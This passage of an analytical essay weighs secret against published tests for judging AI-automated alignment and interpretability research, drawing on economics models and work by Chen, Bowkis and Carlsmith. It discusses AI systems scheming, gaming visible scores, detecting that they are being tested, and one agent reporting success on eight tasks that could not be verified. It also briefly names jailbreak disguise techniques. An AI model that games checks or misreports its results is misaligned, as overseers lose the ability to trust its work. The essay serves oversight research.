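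The best evidence for letting agents see the tests comes from Chen and colleagues, whose agents tuned methods on several benchmarks at once and produced fixes that also worked on a hidden benchmark. The researchers took the visible benchmarks from different sources, so that the surest way to improve on all of them was to change the model's behavior. For jailbreaks, the visible tests disguised harmful requests by adding a string of text, giving the model a role to play, or rewording the request. Sharing results also seemed to help. Without the forum where agents read one another's findings, the best sycophancy method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, although the researchers ran each version only once.

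But the researchers needed tests the agents hadn't optimized for to tell that these fixes carried over. The teams that saw only one benchmark also raised their visible scores, and those scores gave no sign that the jailbreak fixes would fail elsewhere. So the study supports using open checks to develop a result and withheld tests to find out whether the open checks were broad enough.

Reviewers could run withheld tests on a random sample of a pipeline's claims instead of on every claim. If all 50 claims in a sample pass, reviewers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the pipeline's claims would fail, because 0.94⁵⁰ is about 0.05. They would need a new sample after any major change to the pipeline, and the estimate doesn't account for flaws the test can't detect.

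Chen and colleagues point out another limit of open benchmarks. Some failures have no benchmark for agents to optimize, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Withholding tests doesn't solve this problem, because nobody has thought of tests for these failures yet.

### What secrecy costs

Published tests improve because people criticize them. Makelov and colleagues proposed a test for misleading directions, and Wu and colleagues could challenge it only because it was public.

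A secret test may also be wrong, as LIGO's answer key was. A test that two reviewers have just written has had much less scrutiny than the benchmarks Chen and colleagues used. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark, and many of the benchmarks were public, so other researchers could already inspect them.

Withholding tests also makes it harder to hold reviewers accountable. A reviewer who chooses a test after reading a frozen claim could pick one that a rival's claim will fail for irrelevant reasons, or an easy one for a friend's claim. A developer who is told only that the claim failed has little basis for an appeal.

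Writing the withheld tests also takes expert time. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so a reviewer who spends two eight-hour days writing test conversations would cost $2,400 at that rate. An agent in their study cost about $4 an hour, not counting the GPUs, so a full search by five agents over 48 hours cost about $960, less than half as much as the test.

Temporary secrecy avoids some of these problems, because other people can criticize the test once reviewers publish it. To limit favoritism, reviewers could prepare several tests before they see the claim and draw one at random. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the tests. This is a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. An outside reviewer could check the tests for mistakes. These steps take still more expert time, so they probably make sense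 only for claims people intend to rely on.

### When to announce the exam questions

Economists have studied a similar choice in schools, where teachers can announce what an exam will cover or withhold it. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares high-stakes exams to deterring drivers from speeding. He shows that the best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. When learning is difficult, the incentive has to be concentrated by announcing exactly what the exam will cover.

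Suppose an exam can cover only 20 of a course's 100 topics, and each topic a student gets right is worth $10 to that student. If the teacher announces the 20 topics, every student who can learn a topic for less than $10 of effort will learn only those 20. If the teacher keeps them secret, each topic has a 20% chance of appearing, so learning it is worth only $2 on average. A student who can learn a topic for $1 of effort will then learn all 100 topics instead of 20, but one who needs $5 of effort per topic will learn none instead of 20.

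Correcting one more kind of fault in a result is a research pipeline's equivalent of learning a topic. AI agents can correct many routine faults with little effort, which favors keeping the checks secret. On a problem where agents rarely get anything right, announcing the checks would at least give them something to work toward.

Other assumptions fit less well. Lazear's students prepare for questions that might come up, whereas a simple loop like autoresearch keeps whatever raises the score it receives, so a test whose score it never receives has no effect on it. The incentive has to work on the pipeline's developers, who will respond only if failing a test has consequences for them. The limit of 20 topics may not apply either, because a computer can often run 100 checks almost as easily as 20. If the exam covered all 100 topics, the teacher could announce them and both students would learn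 everything. Open checks would then be the better choice, provided somebody could list all 100 topics.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a case where the employer can measure every part of the job but may still benefit from hiding how much each part counts. One of their examples is the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools, whose formula was public. Some schools cut full-time enrollment to raise their students' median test scores.

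In one model, an employer wants an agent to do two tasks, and only the agent knows which is easier. If both tasks earn the same known rate, the agent does only the easier one. The employer can instead announce that a coin flip will decide which task earns more. An agent who dislikes risk will then do some of each, as insurance against the coin landing the wrong way.

Suppose effort on the harder task costs the agent 1.25 times as much. The coin decides which task pays 9 per unit, and the other pays nothing. Let *a* be the effort on the easier task, *b* the effort on the harder one, and *r* the agent's risk aversion, where a higher number means a stronger dislike of uncertain pay. With *r* = 0.1, the paper's formulas give:

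*a* + 1.25*b* = 9 / (1 + 1.25) = 4

*a* − *b* = ln(1.25) / (0.1 × 9) ≈ 0.25

The agent therefore puts about 1.92 units into the easier task and 1.67 into the harder one. With equal, known rates that led to the same overall cost of effort, it would put 4 units into the easier task and none into the harder one. But the result depends heavily on risk aversion. If *r* is 0.01, the split is about 3.16 and 0.68, and if *r* is below about 0.006, the agent ignores the harder task even though the coin might select it.

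The employer must pay a risk-averse agent more to accept uncertain rates. Ederer and colleagues prove that known rates are better if the employer knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the employer has too little need for balance between the tasks.

Two of these conditions favor secrecy for research pipelines. Reviewers usually don't know which checks will be easiest for a pipeline to pass, and they need balance across the checks, since an explanation that passes three and fails a fourth may be worthless. Risk aversion is harder to assume, because nothing in a pipeline that keeps the best of 150 attempts favors a safe result over a gamble. A company that fears an embarrassing public failure might prefer the safe result, so here too the incentive would mainly affect people.

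The model also restricts the employer to simple pay formulas that add up the two tasks. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated public formula could provide the same incentives for less money, but they think agents would struggle to understand it, which isn't a problem for software. The geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used to score methods was a public formula of this kind. If reviewers only want a pipeline to optimize for every known check, they can publish a formula like this without hiding anything.

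In both models, the agent knows everything that might count and is unsure only about what will count. Neither model covers tests that the pipeline's developers never imagined, and secrecy might be most useful for those tests.

### When reviewers don't know what a right answer looks like

Withholding a test is little help if nobody can write a good one. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue that alignment research often has this problem. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new AI is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be convincing and disastrously wrong even if the agents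 doing the research are not scheming.

They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one is one such task. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, but it is easy to supervise. Proving a theorem is not fuzzy, because experts can agree on whether the proof is right.

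Alignment researchers can't avoid such judgments. They can't safely release a dangerous AI to see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests or signals in its activations, and then decide how much they can infer from these. Even in a routine experiment, they must choose which behavior to look for and how to interpret it.

Other sciences have made bad judgments and recovered. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light traveled through a medium called the ether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to give it up. Alignment researchers may not have that long, because if an assessment is too optimistic, a company could deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.

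Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find, partly because developers train agents on human approval. This training discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves, or even rewards, the ones they miss. Suppose a body of work contains 90 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If the agents fix every error that reviewers catch, two rounds of review will leave about one obvious error and eight subtle ones. The work will have far fewer errors, but the same reviewers, who caught 82% of the errors in the first round, would catch only about 18% of those that remain.

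Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a program `scheming_test.py`, revealing to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never think to look. Models can also pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text, which a human reviewer would probably miss.

Reviewers who have to read far more research may also check each piece less carefully. Agents may eventually rely on concepts that no human understands. They may also design the metrics that other agents optimize, so that one unnoticed flaw affects all the later work.

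These are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many errors are still fairly easy to catch, and most of the faults that reviewers found in AI-written interpretability papers were also fairly easy to catch.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every paper is sound, reviewers can combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next AI is not scheming but assume the same theory of why AI agents behave the way they do.

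An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 30% chance that the AI is scheming and reads ten papers, and a safe AI is twice as likely as a scheming one to produce the reassuring result in each. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.04%. But suppose the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming AI would produce reassuring results just as often as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 4%, a hundred times higher, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 4%.

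A test that doesn't depend on the theory would help far more. If a safe AI is ten times as likely to pass it as a scheming one, a pass lowers the chance that the AI is scheming from 4% to about 0.4%. A secret test that relies on the same theory would barely lower it.

Real dependencies are harder to identify. A group of papers can be related even when no two of them are, and the relationships can change. For example, if a new AI learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at once. Reviewers could base the assessment on a few key papers instead, but an agent selecting them would have to judge their importance correctly.

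### What a withheld test can still do

Even if nobody knows the correct explanation, reviewers can check a claim's predictions, such as the one about copying the deception heads' output into another conversation. A failed prediction counts against the claim.

They can also plant an answer in a simpler model, but then they have to decide whether success there is good evidence for the original claim. That may be the kind of judgment that Bowkis and colleagues distrust.

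Some of the proposed experiments would test the review process itself. In one, a red team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team would try to find them with AI help. In others, agents would work on problems that researchers solved after the agents' training cutoff, so the answer is known but the agents haven't seen it. These experiments would show how often a review process misses certain kinds of error.

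Keeping tests secret doesn't help when the people who write them share the pipeline's blind spots. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example from aviation. Aircraft were flying into the ground while their autopilots did what the specification required. Engineers kept asking whether the automation met its specification, and human-factors researchers from outside the field had to introduce ideas such as mode confusion. A secret test of whether the autopilot met its specification would also have missed the problem.

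The same could easily happen in interpretability. Few reviewers would have thought to test for parasite features before the paper describing them appeared. Reviewers can improve the chances that someone will think of the right question by asking people from other fields to write some of the tests, or by having two groups write them independently, but neither method guarantees it.

### Remedies that don't depend on secrecy

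Reviewers can find many faults without withheld tests by running the code, as MechEvalAgent did, and reading the full logs. They can do this only if those files are released. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 research systems and found that 20 had released code, but only nine had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. The survey did not check whether the code worked. Requiring complete logs would take less work than writing withheld tests, and the logs would also show how many attempts had failed.

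Freezing a claim before its test is also cheap but, like the alignment agents' mini-papers, does little about selection pressure.

Checks that a pipeline applies to itself are weaker. The survey found nine systems that used their results to choose the next step. Seven relied on an internal signal, such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer, and an eighth came with no evidence that its feedback loop worked as described. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020, used physical measurements to choose each new experiment. These counts are rough, because a second person who classified ten of the systems from their abstracts agreed with the first about the level of autonomy for only five.

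An AI judge tends to favor text that it would have been likely to write, and a generator from the same model family produces such text. A pipeline can therefore improve its score without improving its research. According to the survey, a panel of different models reduces this bias only to the extent that the models really differ. Debate between copies of one model helps little, since they are likely to find the same false claims plausible. Measuring the judge's uncertainty reveals its unreliability but adds no evidence about the claim being judged. In one audit the survey cites, an agent reported success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the results could be verified.

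The survey concludes that real independence comes from a check the generator can't write for itself, such as a program that has to run correctly or a measurement of the physical world. Such a check doesn't have to be secret: a proof checker is public and still rejects most false proofs, although Google's agents found a flaw in one such checker. Keeping a question secret provides little independence if an AI from the pipeline's own model family grades the answer.

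Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to have invented one that good. If Bob were superintelligent, the second reason would disappear, and the same story would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers who read a pipeline's logs evaluate its process. A withheld test mainly evaluates the pipeline's output, though a long record of passing such tests is also evidence about the process.

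When direct evaluation is too difficult, people can use AI to help them evaluate, an approach called scalable oversight. They might divide a question into smaller ones, or listen to two AI systems argue about it. Carlsmith doubts that this always works, because even with such help, a large team of ordinary crowd workers would probably struggle to evaluate new research in string theory. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgments, and that existing methods can't properly combine answers whose errors are related.

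Scalable oversight therefore can't yet replace withheld tests, and researchers need withheld answers to find out whether it works. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in a specialized field out of an AI's training data, then asking scientists from outside that field to reproduce them with the AI's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find ones they had missed.

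### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about which kind of research people mean. Carlsmith separates work that aims to raise a number, ordinary science that experiments or mathematics can check, and conceptual research that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He puts interpretability experiments in the second group and is fairly optimistic about automating them. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about what people conclude from such experiments. The two views are compatible for a claim like the twelve deception heads. Experiments can show whether the heads respond to role-play, but whether they make a future model safe to deploy is a much harder question that no single test will answer.

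People also disagree about whether a list of open checks can be broad enough. Those who favor openness can point to fixes that carried over after agents tuned them on only three to five benchmarks. Skeptics can reply that interpretability researchers keep finding new ways for a false explanation to pass. If the list is nearly complete, withheld tests will mostly confirm what the open checks already found, and experts' time would be better spent adding to the list. A high score on the open checks could be misleading if important gaps remain, and reviewers would then need some results that the pipeline had no chance to select for.

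The consequences of a mistake matter as well. Carlsmith notes that a flawed result in capabilities research may waste a training run, but researchers can then try again, whereas they may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case. A wrong claim about a circuit in GPT-2 Small does little harm if someone corrects it two years later, so publishing the checks and waiting for criticism may be enough. If a company wants to use a similar claim to justify deploying a powerful model, even a strong supporter of open checks might want an independent test first.

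It is less clear what to do when the stakes are that high and nobody can write a convincing test. Someone who trusts the reviewers' judgment might accept several kinds of indirect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues would want better ways to supervise the research before anyone relied on the assessment, because reviewers can make the same mistakes as the pipeline and as one another.
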